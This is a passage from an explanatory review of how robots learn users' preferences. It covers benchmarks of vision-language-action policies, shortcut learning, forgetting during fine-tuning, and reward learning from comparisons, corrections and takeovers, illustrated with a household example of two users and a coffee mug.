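$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum \big\| F^{\top} \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \big\|^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The sum runs over situations that the robot observes as $o_R$ and the person observes as $o_H$. The first term measures how closely a linear map $F$ can reconstruct the person's summary from the robot's. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises a large robot summary, because each extra dimension could encode an irrelevant detail such as a background colour.

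Raw camera images contain the distance to the laptop, but it is hard to extract from them, and they also contain a great deal that doesn't matter. A short list of features written by an engineer is easy to use but may leave out the laptop. Reward-based methods face the same difficulty, since a reward function that only weighs speed and tilt cannot express a preference about laptops. Bobu and colleagues base their argument on a review of more than 100 papers, not on an experiment of their own. Their measure also depends on $\phi_H$, which researchers can only estimate by asking people.

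### Testing whether models can infer an unstated preference

Large models trained on web text and images might already share enough human concepts to work out what a demonstrator cared about. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test this in simulated homes, offices and shops. A model gets three unlabelled demonstrations from the same user, then a vague instruction in a new scene, such as "prepare an apple". It has to work out which of the user's habits applies and write a plan. The main experiments cover choices, such as whether to keep eggs in the fridge or the pantry, and the order of tasks, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it.

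Some models received video, and others received a written log of objects and actions, which removed any difficulty with visual perception. The table shows how often four of the models named the right preference, with and without the demonstrations.

| Model and input | Choices, with demonstrations | Choices, without | Order, with demonstrations | Order, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EILEV, video | 38% | 5% | 33% | 0% |
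| Gemini-3.1-Pro, video | 63% | 32% | 52% | 14% |
| Claude-Opus-4.7, log | 90% | 82% | 77% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5, log | 92% | 82% | 78% | 19% |

Newer models have since appeared, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores. With a written log, the strongest models could predict most choices from common sense, and the demonstrations added only about ten points. The order of jobs was much harder to predict from common sense, and the demonstrations helped much more there. Video was harder than text throughout.

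The models also did worse when the test took place in a different room from the demonstrations. Gemini-3.1-Pro identified 68% of the order preferences in the same room and 52% in a new one. GPT-5.5, working from logs, dropped from 87% to 78%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the video models partly tied the preference to the room's appearance. Brief actions were also easy to miss. After demonstrations of washing fruit before cutting it, Gemini-3.1-Pro often skipped the washing.

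The benchmark also separates inferring a preference from acting on it, by counting the edits needed to turn a model's plan into the correct one. For preferences about choices, where a correct plan averages 16 steps, Gemini-3.1-Pro's plans needed 8.7 edits when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 4.3 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and 0.2 when the researchers supplied the true preference. So almost all the error came from inference. For preferences about the order of jobs, where plans average 36 steps, about 10 edits remained even with the true preference, so planning also caused errors.

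These results concern written plans, not motor commands. The main experiments also leave out the benchmark's finer preferences, such as tap temperature or slice thickness, which are the closest to Marta's and Joel's wishes about pressure. The demonstrations are synthetic, so they don't show how well a person could have performed them.

### Knowing what you want and failing to show it

Merker and colleagues tested 12 people on a real robot arm. They told the participants that a mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people, and reminded them before each condition, so everyone knew what the demonstrations should convey. The robot's learned reward captured one of these goals poorly, and the participants gave three demonstrations to improve it. In one condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed what it would currently do. In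 a third, it named the goal it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop.

Only the demonstrations that followed a named goal improved the learned reward on average, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations given without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those people gave after watching the robot made it worse by 0.016. Seeing the robot's mistake was apparently not enough for people to correct it. The effects are small, and naming a goal may not explain the whole difference, because the algorithm also gave that goal extra weight when it learned from those demonstrations. Still, people's unguided demonstrations did not improve the reward on average, even though they knew all four goals.

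Merker and colleagues suggest that controlling several things at once is too demanding. Remote control adds to the difficulty. An unfamiliar device can make people four to seven times slower, so a wipe that takes Marta 5 seconds by hand could take her 20 to 35 seconds through the robot. She wants quick wiping, but behaviour cloning will learn the slow version. The recording doesn't show whether a person wiped slowly because they like to or because they were struggling with a joystick.

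A demonstrator can sometimes neglect a goal without doing harm. In simulations by the same team, a demonstrator who ignored height above the table still produced data that led to a good reward, because paths that served the other three goals tended to stay low.

### Would more varied recordings help?

An obvious reply is that three recordings are too few, and that a larger and more varied set would settle what Joel wants. For the ambiguity between explanations, this is often right. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, analyse a dataset with two equal halves that share neither camera viewpoints nor tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the viewpoint then reveals this much about the task:

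$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

$C$ is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the halves, measured as entropy in bits. If each half has one viewpoint and one task, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$, so a policy can select the task from the viewpoint alone, without using the instruction. If each half has two viewpoints and two tasks, with all four pairings equally common, $C = 4$ and $\bar{I} = 0.5$. Letting the halves overlap further weakens the link between viewpoint and task.

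In a test on a real arm, the VLA π0 was trained on one object from one viewpoint and another object from a second viewpoint. It succeeded in only 20% of attempts when the viewpoints were swapped. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints raised this to 75%. But adding viewpoints can also hurt performance. In simulation, going from two viewpoints to ten while giving each task its own viewpoint cut a smaller VLA's success on new combinations to zero, because the model could again infer the task from the viewpoint.

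So Joel should record with the laptop in several places, and change its position independently of everything else. But to know to do this, he has to know that the robot can't tell whether the laptop's position matters. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues that for VLAs, too, more data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation. Merker and colleagues' method tries to find the relevant feature automatically. It compares how much each feature varies in the person's demonstrations with how much it varies in simulated demonstrations by someone who cares about it and by someone who doesn't. It then asks the person about the features that the demonstrations most likely leave unclear. In simulation, this generally recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random.

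Recording more demonstrations helps less when a person struggles with the controls. Extra recordings average out random slips, but if remote control slows Marta down every time, the average will be slow too. Practice or a better device would help her more.

More recordings of Joel would describe his habits more accurately, but they could not reveal that he wants something other than what he does. If the students in the driving simulator had driven ten times as far, a policy could have matched their driving more closely, but many of them would still have preferred a more cautious ride. They could try to drive the way they would like a car to drive them, but Basu and colleagues doubt that people can do this, and on most tasks about half or more of their students could not identify their own driving. Joel can, however, watch the robot carry the mug past his laptop and say that it came too close.

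## How well do current robot policies follow a user's preference?

Joel can most easily pass on what he noticed by adding it to the instruction, as in "Bring the coffee, and keep the mug away from the laptop." That only helps if the policy acts on the second half of the sentence. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether six VLAs do so, using their benchmark LIBERO-PeRM.

### Scoring the task and the preference separately

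LIBERO-PeRM extends LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each of its 312 tasks combines a job, a layout of objects and a preference condition, which can be "no preference". The prompt has separate labelled slots for the job and the preference.

A person recorded one demonstration of each skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle, and a motion planner generated many variations from different starting positions. An AI model edited the layout where a preference required it. For a user who likes red objects, for example, it added a red object of the right kind and made the instruction general enough to cover both objects.

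The test software measures motion preferences, such as speed and clearance, from the robot's trajectory. For preferences about skills, an AI model also inspects images to see, for instance, where the gripper touched the mug. For user profiles, the software checks which objects the robot handled. Attempt $n$ then gets a label $d_n$ of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, and preference satisfaction over $N$ attempts is

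$$\frac{g_1 d_1 + g_2 d_2 + \dots + g_N d_N}{N}$$

Here $g_n$ is 1 if attempt $n$ completed the task and 0 otherwise. A robot that keeps 30 cm from Joel's laptop and then drops the mug therefore scores zero.

Suppose the robot delivers the mug in eight of ten attempts, with a label of 1 in two of them and 1/4 in the other six. Task success is 80%, and satisfaction is (2 + 1.5)/10, or 35%. Dividing satisfaction by success gives the average label among the successful attempts, here 0.44. This average helps distinguish robots that ignore the preference from robots that fail at the task.

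### Results without preference training

None of the six models had any training on the benchmark's preferences. The table gives success and satisfaction in per cent.

| Model | No preference: success | Motion: success / satisfaction | Skill: success / satisfaction | User profile: success / satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 / 24.4 | 100 / 25.0 | 19.1 / 19.1 |
| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 / 27.6 | 73.1 / 18.3 | 17.7 / 17.7 |
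| GR00T N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 / 20.7 | 76.9 / 11.5 | 9.8 / 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 / 7.3 | 64.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 / 10.2 | 71.8 / 3.6 | 0 / 0 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 / 4.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

π0.5, a successor to Physical Intelligence's π0, completed almost every motion and skill task but satisfied few of the preferences. Its satisfaction is exactly a quarter of its success in both columns, as if its successes had an average label of 1/4. Across the other models, the average label among successes ranges from 0.05 to 0.35.

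Even these low scores may overstate how much the models followed the preferences. Li and colleagues don't define what a label of 1/4 means, and they don't report how a robot would score on the same preferences without being told about them. A robot that already moves in straight lines would satisfy the preference "move straight" without using the instruction. So we can't tell from the benchmark how much of π0.5's 24% came from following the instruction. Li and colleagues conclude that π0.5 completed the tasks while ignoring the preferences.

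*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) took failed attempts by five VLAs in simulation and reran each one twice, once with a correction added to the prompt, such as moving the gripper further left, and once with the opposite correction. In that example, a policy that uses the words should end up with its gripper further left in the first rerun than in the second. The movements differed in the right direction about 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if a policy ignored the words.

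The corrections didn't turn many failed attempts into successes either. For three general-purpose VLAs, 13% of reruns succeeded with the correct advice and 12% with the opposite advice. With new random numbers and no advice, 28% succeeded. That last comparison slightly favors retrying without advice, because the reruns with advice kept the random numbers that had already led to failure.

Park and colleagues also built tasks in which the robot could tell the right way to act only from the instruction. It had to grasp a carrot by its green or orange end, or put a spoon on the near or far half of a towel. Among successful attempts, the publicly released models followed the instruction 54.5% and 52.5% of the time, again close to chance. In the hardest task, a transparent barrier blocked one side of the carrot and the instruction named the open side. Every attempt that reached the carrot went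 over the barrier. Joel's request should be easier than this one because his laptop is easier to see than a transparent barrier.

#### When the preference changes the object

In the user-profile column, every model's success and satisfaction scores are identical. Choosing the wrong object apparently counts as failing the task, so the two scores measure the same thing there. The low success rates in that column may be caused by a problem that has little to do with preferences.

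In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. On a real robot, π0.5 completed the new task in 5.8% of trials and still completed the original one in 74.2%. GR00T N1.7 completed the new task in 3.3% and the original in 90.8%. The researchers point out that many robot datasets pair each scene with a single target, so a policy can infer the task from the image alone.

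π0.5 still completed 79% of LIBERO's long tasks when whole instructions were replaced with random sentences, compared with 92% with the correct instructions. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a robot is using what the user said. A policy that still reaches for juice when asked for milk is unlikely to respond to a preference such as "prefers dairy products".

### Training on demonstrations of preferences

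Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on their preference demonstrations with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. On layouts from the training data, the model reached 85% success and 82% satisfaction, so almost every success also met the preference. VLAs can therefore learn to follow these instructions, and π0.5 had lacked suitable training data.

When the same tasks and preferences appeared in unseen layouts, success fell to 37% and satisfaction to 28%. Most of the drop in satisfaction came from failed attempts, since the average label among successful attempts fell only from 0.97 to 0.76. For user profiles, it fell further, from 0.98 to 0.61. Joel's kitchen becomes a new layout whenever somebody rearranges the table, so the lower figures are a better guide to the results he would get.

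The training data also limits which instructions a policy can learn to follow. Park and colleagues suspected that VLAs ignore advice on how to move because each recording usually has a single instruction for all the reaching, grasping and carrying. They divided 43,771 recordings into segments and had a language model write a sentence about the movement in each. After training on these sentences, the five VLAs moved in the stated direction in 84% of the correction tests, up from 53%. But they did no better than chance with the carrot and the towel, and still went over the barrier. Nearly all the new sentences described directions of movement, and very few mentioned parts of objects.

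*ExecVLA* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on instructions that specify how to do a task, for example to grasp the lower half of a carrot and place it on the left side of a plate. Its new model, which separates the goal of an action from the manner of carrying it out, followed these details in 76.5% and 70.4% of attempts on two simulated datasets. A more standard model reached 70.0% and 61.5% after the same training. The new design helped, but most of the ability seems to come from the detailed instructions. On a real arm, the new model followed the details 65% of the time in tasks it had trained on.

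#### Which extra recordings help

Li and colleagues compared several ways of dividing up a fixed total of 2,250 demonstrations. Spreading them over five layouts worked better than recording more repetitions in two or three. Including demonstrations of the same jobs without a preference also helped, even when no layouts were added.

The shortcuts discussed earlier suggest why. If every recording of a particular table comes with the instruction "keep away from the stove", the robot can learn to take the detour whenever it sees that table. If another recording shows the same table and a direct route, but no stated preference, only the words can explain the difference in route. More recordings of the detour would not teach the policy to connect the detour to the words.

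More data also improved results in unseen layouts, but when both the layout and the task were new, performance stayed low at every scale tested.

### Learning one thing and losing another

A household robot needs to do ordinary jobs as well as personalised ones. Li and colleagues compared three ways of training π0.5 for both. One version trained only on preference demonstrations, a mixed version trained on these and ordinary LIBERO demonstrations together, and a sequential version trained on the ordinary ones first and the preference ones afterwards. Every column in the table except the first shows preference satisfaction in per cent. The last column is for prompts that only hint at the preference. For instance, a prompt that says a mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch implies picking it up by the handle.

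| Training | Success with no preference | Motion | Skill | User profile | Hinted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | not reported | 85.4 | 76.7 | 85.2 | 42.6 |
| Mixed | 91.0 | 66.1 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 70.1 |
| Sequential | 52.3 | 67.4 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 68.3 |

After sequential training, the robot failed almost half of the jobs that came without a preference. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data overwrites what a network had already learned. Mixed training largely avoided it and did best in most columns, but it lowered satisfaction of motion preferences by 19 points. That makes it a poor choice for Marta and Joel, who care about speed, clearance and pressure. The drop may have occurred because the ordinary demonstrations all use a standard speed and path, which pulls the policy back towards both. It could also be partly luck, because each figure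 averages ten test runs of a single trained model, and retraining might give a different result.

Fine-tuning can also make a policy forget how to follow preferences. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, trained a policy on simulated pick-and-place tasks with labelled preferences, such as grasping an object low or high. On new objects, it followed the requested grasp height 88% of the time and completed 85% of the tasks. They then fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations with the new objects, half low and half high, without preference labels. Task success rose to 95%, but the policy followed the requested height only 50% of the time, which is chance.

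This is the mixture problem from earlier, because without labels nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two styles. If the manufacturer sends Joel's robot an update that improves its pouring, the robot could stop responding to his requests for more clearance, and a test of task success would show only the improvement.

Hong and colleagues fix this by also training the original model to name the preference shown in a recording. A frozen copy of the model then labels the new demonstrations before fine-tuning. With these labels, the robot used the requested grasp height 90% of the time and kept its 95% success rate. Shuffling the labels brought the 90% figure back down to 55%, so the improvement depends on accurate labels.

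Forgetting is at least as severe on real robots. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught π0.5 five single-arm jobs one after another. It then averaged 31 out of 100 across the five jobs, with a zero on the second, compared with an average of 87 for models trained on one job each. Mixing some stored demonstrations of the earlier jobs into each new round of training raised the average to 97. Storing as little as 2% of the demonstrations was enough to prevent an overall decline on the earlier jobs.

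*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar results in simulation. Without replay, training on later tasks cut π0's success rate on earlier ones by 56 to 70 percentage points. Replaying about a fifth of the old data removed the loss. Brief fine-tuning also restored skills that seemed lost, so some of the knowledge had survived.

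Forgetting isn't inevitable even without replay. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little or no forgetting when a pretrained VLA used reinforcement learning with LoRA to learn new tasks from its own attempts. Li and colleagues' sequential version also used LoRA but learned from demonstrations, and it forgot a great deal. These experiments concern whole tasks, and nobody has yet shown that the same remedies protect a preference such as Joel's clearance.

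### Combining and separating preferences

Joel wants the mug to move slowly and stay away from the laptop. A policy that stored speed and clearance as separate settings could learn each one alone and then apply both. Li and colleagues trained a policy on two preferences separately, then asked for both at once. The robot succeeded 58.3% of the time on the separate preferences and 25% of the time on the pair. Satisfaction matched success in both cases, so the robot met every preference in the prompt whenever it finished the job, and in the other 75% of attempts at the pair it failed the job itself. The policy could sometimes combine two preferences, but doing so often disrupted the rest of its behaviour.

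The reverse test gives clearer evidence that the robot does not learn preferences as separate settings. The training data contained one preference alone and the same preference together with a second, and the test asked for the second alone. For Joel, this would mean training on "slow" and on "slow and far from the laptop", then asking only for "far from the laptop". A person could easily work out what the extra words meant, but the robot completed 37.5% of the tasks and scored 0% on satisfaction. It had apparently learned the two preferences as a single pattern of movement and could not separate the second from the first.

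These tests are small. The suite has 64 tasks, but each combination of job and layout is repeated under four preference conditions, so there are about 16 different combinations. The suite also never includes more than two preferences.

Hong and colleagues report a much better result for pairs. Their policy had to release an object from low or high above a tray, and in the centre or a corner, and it followed both preferences in 93.8% of attempts. But all four combinations were in its training data, so it never had to combine two preferences that appeared only separately in training. When the data covers every combination, a policy can learn each one as a separate style. Covering every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten preferences with two options each have 1,024 combinations.

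#### Conflicting requests

Marta and Joel might leave the same robot conflicting standing requests, one for fast delivery and one for slow. Li and colleagues gave π0.5 pairs of incompatible preferences and scored it on whichever one it satisfied better. This scoring is generous, because a robot that happens to move fast or slow still gets credit for satisfying one of the two. Success fell from 73% to 66%, and satisfaction from 63% to 48%. π0.5 did not consistently favor either preference, and the rates at which it followed the two differed by about 11 points.

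In other tests, the robot could not do the job without breaking the preference. It did the job and broke the preference in 33% of attempts, followed the preference but failed the job in 29%, and did neither in 38%. A robot that represented the goal and the preference separately could give up one and carry out the other properly, but the most common outcome was failing at both. A person would probably ask what to do, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices the conflict or asks about it.

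### What changes outside the simulator

LIBERO-PeRM runs entirely in simulation and leaves out preferences that people can't put into words. Its planner-generated demonstrations are probably more regular than recordings of people, which may make a preference easier to learn. The robot also has no record of past interactions, so it can't learn from Joel's earlier complaints and needs his preference in every prompt. The tests don't cover π0.7, a newer model whose training prompts describe both the goal of a task and how to do it.

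Jiang and colleagues' real-robot trials agree with the simulated benchmark in one respect: models without suitable training mostly ignored what the instruction changed.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic that a preference can carry over to a new task. They trained a real robot arm to carry objects around an obstacle on a near or a far path, then adapted it to pushing a bowl around an obstacle. It took the requested path in all 20 trials. They also taught it direct and bank shots in air hockey, then adapted it to billiards, where it played the requested shot in 17 of 20 trials. Across both new tasks, it followed 37 of 40 requests, while a policy fine-tuned without labels followed 21. The two policies completed the tasks about equally often, in 38 and 36 of 40 trials, so measuring only task success would have missed almost all of the difference.

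These results are far better than the 28% satisfaction Li and colleagues found in unseen layouts, but here the robot received 100 demonstrations of each new task, half in each style, and only had to choose between two options. Li and colleagues' robot had no recordings from the new layout. To give Joel the same results, somebody would have to record each new job both close to the laptop and far from it.

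## How do reward-based methods adapt a robot to a user?

Reward-based methods use Joel's feedback to estimate how much he values qualities such as speed and clearance. When the job or the room changes, they compute new movements from those estimates. The aim is to avoid recording each new job in every style.

### From answers to weights

Engineers begin by choosing *reward features*, the measurable aspects of behaviour that might matter to a user. For the mug, suppose there are two, speed and clearance from the laptop, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The features of a trajectory $\tau$ form a list of numbers, $\phi(\tau)$. The usual model of the user's reward is a weighted sum:

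$$R(\tau) = w \cdot \phi(\tau) = w_1 \times \text{speed} + w_2 \times \text{clearance}$$

Each user has their own weights $w$ for a shared set of features. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider a simple weighted sum reasonable because each feature can be as complex as the designers like.

To learn the weights, the robot can show the user two trajectories, A and B, and ask which is better. People don't always answer consistently, so the model gives each answer a probability:

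$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(B) - R(A))}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the user picks B half the time. As B's reward rises further above A's, the probability that the user picks B approaches 1.

Suppose the designers allow for only two kinds of user, a hurried one like Marta with weights (2, 1) and a cautious one like Joel with weights (1, 2). Trajectory A is fast and close to the laptop, with features (0.9, 0.2). Trajectory B is slower and further away, with features (0.5, 0.8). For a hurried user, A is worth 2.0 and B is worth 1.8, so the model predicts a 45% chance that this user chooses B. For a cautious user, A is worth 1.3 and B is worth 2.1, so the predicted chance of choosing B rises to 69%.

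The robot starts with even odds, and Joel chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is cautious becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.69}{0.5 \times 0.69 + 0.5 \times 0.45} \approx 0.61$$

A second identical answer raises it to about 0.70. (This treats the second answer as fresh evidence. If Joel is only repeating himself from memory, it isn't, so a real system would vary the question.)

That still leaves a lot of doubt. Joel would have to choose B seven times in a row to bring the probability above 95%. He probably won't, because under the model even a cautious user chooses A 31% of the time, and each A lowers the probability. So the robot needs roughly 25 answers on average just to tell two kinds of user apart.

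But the estimate is useful even where Joel has never demonstrated anything. Suppose the robot has three possible routes for carrying his mug across the study, where a laptop sits on a low table. The last column weights the two kinds of user by their probabilities after Joel's two answers, 30% and 70%.

| Route | Speed | Clearance | Reward if hurried | Reward if cautious | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
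| Direct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.34 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| Long | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.92 |

The robot takes the long route. Before Joel answered, the middle and long routes would have tied at 1.80. Nobody had to record a delivery in the study, but the robot needed to predict each route's speed and clearance.

When there are only a few routes, a planner can score them all. For more complex movements, reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, criticise most methods for training this policy from scratch. The policy then learns only from the learned reward, so it has to learn from Joel's answers both how to deliver coffee and how he likes it delivered. Their method leaves a pre-trained policy unchanged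 and adds a network that adjusts its actions. One part of the training objective keeps the adjusted actions close to the originals, and another aligns their order of priority with the learned reward. In simulated assistive tasks and a study with eight people, this method personalised the robot better than earlier methods, with less loss of task performance.

### Choosing what to ask

A demonstration shows an action at every time step, whereas a comparison gives only one answer about two whole trajectories. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) therefore has the robot choose questions by how much information it expects from the answers. Suppose Joel compares the fastest and closest trajectory, (1, 0), with the slowest and most distant one, (0, 1). A cautious user picks the second 73% of the time and a hurried user only 27%. If Joel picks the second every time, the probability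 that he is cautious rises above 95% after three answers instead of seven. Allowing for inconsistent answers, the robot needs about six on average instead of 25.

A common rule is to choose the question that maximises *information gain*, meaning one whose answer the robot can't predict but the user can give easily. Dennler, Shi and colleagues describe a side effect of this rule. The robot can't predict how Joel will rank trajectories that it scores equally, and once its estimate of his weights is good, the sets of trajectories the rule selects tend to have low rewards. Joel would keep seeing mediocre deliveries while the estimate improved, and he might well conclude that his answers were having no effect.

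An alternative called CMA-ES generates random variations around a current best guess, asks the user to rank them, and moves the guess towards those ranked highly. The trajectories get better over time, but they often look so alike that people can't rank them reliably. Dennler and colleagues propose CMA-ES-IG, which generates many variations, sorts them into clusters and shows the user one from the centre of each. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of the set, then the best of those that remain.

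In a test of CMA-ES-IG, 14 people taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small social robot to make happy, sad or angry gestures. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the robot's adaptation 5.2 with CMA-ES-IG, 4.7 with CMA-ES and 4.5 with information gain. They also preferred CMA-ES-IG overall. The participants were university students, and the study measured their impressions, not whether they got the handover they most wanted.

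A process that users find pleasant doesn't always produce the most accurate estimate. In simulation, the researchers scored how well the estimated weights matched the true ones over 30 rankings, with 1 as a perfect match. With four features, information gain scored 0.93 and CMA-ES-IG scored 0.88. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG scored higher, at 0.52 to information gain's 0.37, but neither method matched the weights well.

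Sometimes a robot has no reason to ask a question, because no answer would change what it does. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) have the robot ask only when it expects the answer to improve its next action by more than a set threshold. In Joel's study, the best route has an expected reward of 1.80 at even odds. An answer about A and B would raise this to 1.84 on average, and an answer about the two extreme trajectories would raise it to 1.87. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot would ask about the extremes but not about A and B. If somebody took the laptop away, all the routes would have the same clearance, so the fastest would be best for both kinds of user and the robot wouldn't ask anything.

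Myers and colleagues tried this with 22 people in a driving simulation, where the car asked questions such as whether to slow down or change lanes. For participants who cared more about speed than lane, the car's average speed ended up 7.9% away from the one they wanted, compared with 14.7% for a car that asked whenever it was uncertain and 11.3% for one that asked at random, even though both of those asked slightly more questions. Participants had stated their preferred speed and lane beforehand, and the researchers told them to express consistent preferences, which probably made their answers more consistent than Joel's would be. Myers and colleagues note that people can easily compare two lane changes but may struggle to compare two commands to a robot arm, and that their method assumes people answer immediately.

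### Demonstrations, pushes and takeovers

Comparisons and rankings require the user's time and attention, but no skill with the robot. Other kinds of feedback can convey more information at once, but require more from the user.

Inverse reinforcement learning treats a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. In the maximum-entropy version that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the probability of a trajectory in a predictable environment is proportional to $e^{w \cdot \phi(\tau)}$, as in Merker and colleagues' model without its term for attention. If only two trajectories were possible, this probability would be given by the comparison formula above. The algorithm looks for the weights $w$ that make the demonstrations most probable. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of an expert driving across a city. A cloned policy might learn to turn right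 at a particular junction, whereas a learned reward might capture the driver's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. That preference also applies at junctions the driver never visited.

An earlier method, apprenticeship learning, repeatedly finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is small. If the new policy's total feature values are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, its total reward is also within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's for any weights of length 1 or less. The robot can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator without identifying the true weights, at least in the setting where the demonstrations took place.

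When reward-based methods use demonstrations, users again face the difficulties of steering a robot arm and showing what they want. One of Bıyık's methods reduces this burden by using demonstrations only for a rough first estimate of the weights, then refining that estimate with comparisons.

A push can be quicker than either. Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and colleagues proposed in 2017 that when a person pushes a moving robot arm, the robot should treat the push as information about the reward and not just as a disturbance to resist. The robot works out how its whole planned trajectory would change if it gave way to the push, and then updates the weights:

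$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big[\phi(\tau_{\text{pushed}}) - \phi(\tau_{\text{planned}})\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Suppose the robot starts with Marta's weights, (2, 1), and plans trajectory A. Joel pushes the arm away from his laptop, which changes the features from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.6). With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights become (1.95, 1.2), so the robot keeps a little more clearance from then on.

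The push also lowered the weight on speed, although Joel only wanted more distance. A follow-up paper in 2018 addressed this by updating the weight of only one feature per correction. Joel still has to stand within reach and notice the problem before the mug passes the laptop, and the robot's arm has to be safe to touch.

A person can also take over the controls. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, turn takeovers into preferences that train the policy directly, with no separate reward function. A display shows where the robot will go over the next second if it repeats its current action, and the person takes control if that path looks bad. The algorithm records that the person prefers their own action to the robot's in the current state and the next few predicted states. Training replaces the rewards in the comparison formula with the log-probabilities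 of the two actions, multiplied by a constant, and adds ordinary behaviour cloning on the person's actions.

In a driving simulator, a human supervisor controlled the car for 2,900 of 10,000 steps, and the resulting policy completed 76% of its test drives. The best earlier method reached 46% with 4,900 steps of human control, and a policy cloned from 20,000 recorded steps completed none. Applying each preference to more predicted future states helped up to about four steps, beyond which the person's correction increasingly failed to fit the predicted situation.

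The method requires someone to watch the whole time. Cai and colleagues also assume that the supervisor always gives the best correction, and they tested the method only in simulation. In those tests, the supervisor took over mostly to prevent crashes, which are easier to spot than a mug passing 25 cm from a laptop instead of 30 cm. If Joel doesn't correct the mug's path, the robot may treat his silence as approval.

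### One reward for a group of users

Each answer from a user contains little information, so it makes sense to learn from people with similar tastes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PREC, in which each user labels short clips of robot movement as good or bad.

PREC first trains a network on everyone's clips, without using the labels, to predict how each action changes the robot's state. The network's internal summary of the movement becomes the input for the rewards, and labelling mistakes can't distort it because the labels played no part in the training. The algorithm then creates a chosen number of reward models and alternates between assigning each user to the model that best explains their labels and retraining each model on the labels of its assigned users. Labels from everyone else count for 5% as much,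 which keeps a model with few users from overfitting. After eight rounds, reinforcement learning on previously recorded movements produces one policy for each model.

Matching a person to an existing reward takes much less data than learning a new one. If one model gives each of Joel's labels a probability of 0.60 and another gives each 0.55, a single label hardly distinguishes them, but after fifty labels the likelihood ratio is nearly 80 to 1 in favour of the first.

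Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 scripted users and four simulated walking and running robots. The users placed different weights on features such as steady posture, regular gait and energy use, and each labelled 50 or 100 clips. With three or five groups, PREC gave higher satisfaction than one shared reward or a separate reward for each user, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. These advantages mostly remained when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

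The best method depends on how many labels each user provides. On the one robot tested with different numbers of labels, grouping did substantially better with 10 to 50 labels per user, but separate rewards gave the highest average satisfaction with 500. The shared reward did surprisingly well for the least satisfied users when there were few labels, but much worse as contradictory labels accumulated.

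Kim and colleagues think grouping would be worthwhile even with plenty of data, because somebody has to validate every policy before people use it. Their example is the powered leg exoskeleton, which US regulators treat as a medical device that needs software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A company can do this more easily for five policies than for ten thousand. This is a strong argument for devices that can injure their wearers, although the paper doesn't estimate the cost. The argument is weaker for a robot that plans its movements from a reward, because engineers might be able to validate one planner over a limited range of weights, with a hard limit on force, and let each user's weights vary within that range.

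Grouping also loses some personalisation. If Joel's group generally wants 20 cm of clearance, he gets about 20 cm, even if he would prefer a different distance. PREC's experiments used scripted users with three known features, so they can't show how well real people fit into groups.

### When the features leave something out

A reward model whose only features are speed and clearance can't represent how hard a robot presses on a table. If the robot shows Joel two wipes that differ only in pressure, their features are identical, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice whatever the weights are. Joel's choice therefore doesn't change the estimated weights, even if he picks the light wipe a hundred times.

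The problem is worse if the light wipes he sees also happen to be slow. His answers then raise the weight on slowness, so the robot learns to wipe slowly but may still press hard. More answers of the same kind only make the robot more confident that he wants slow wipes.

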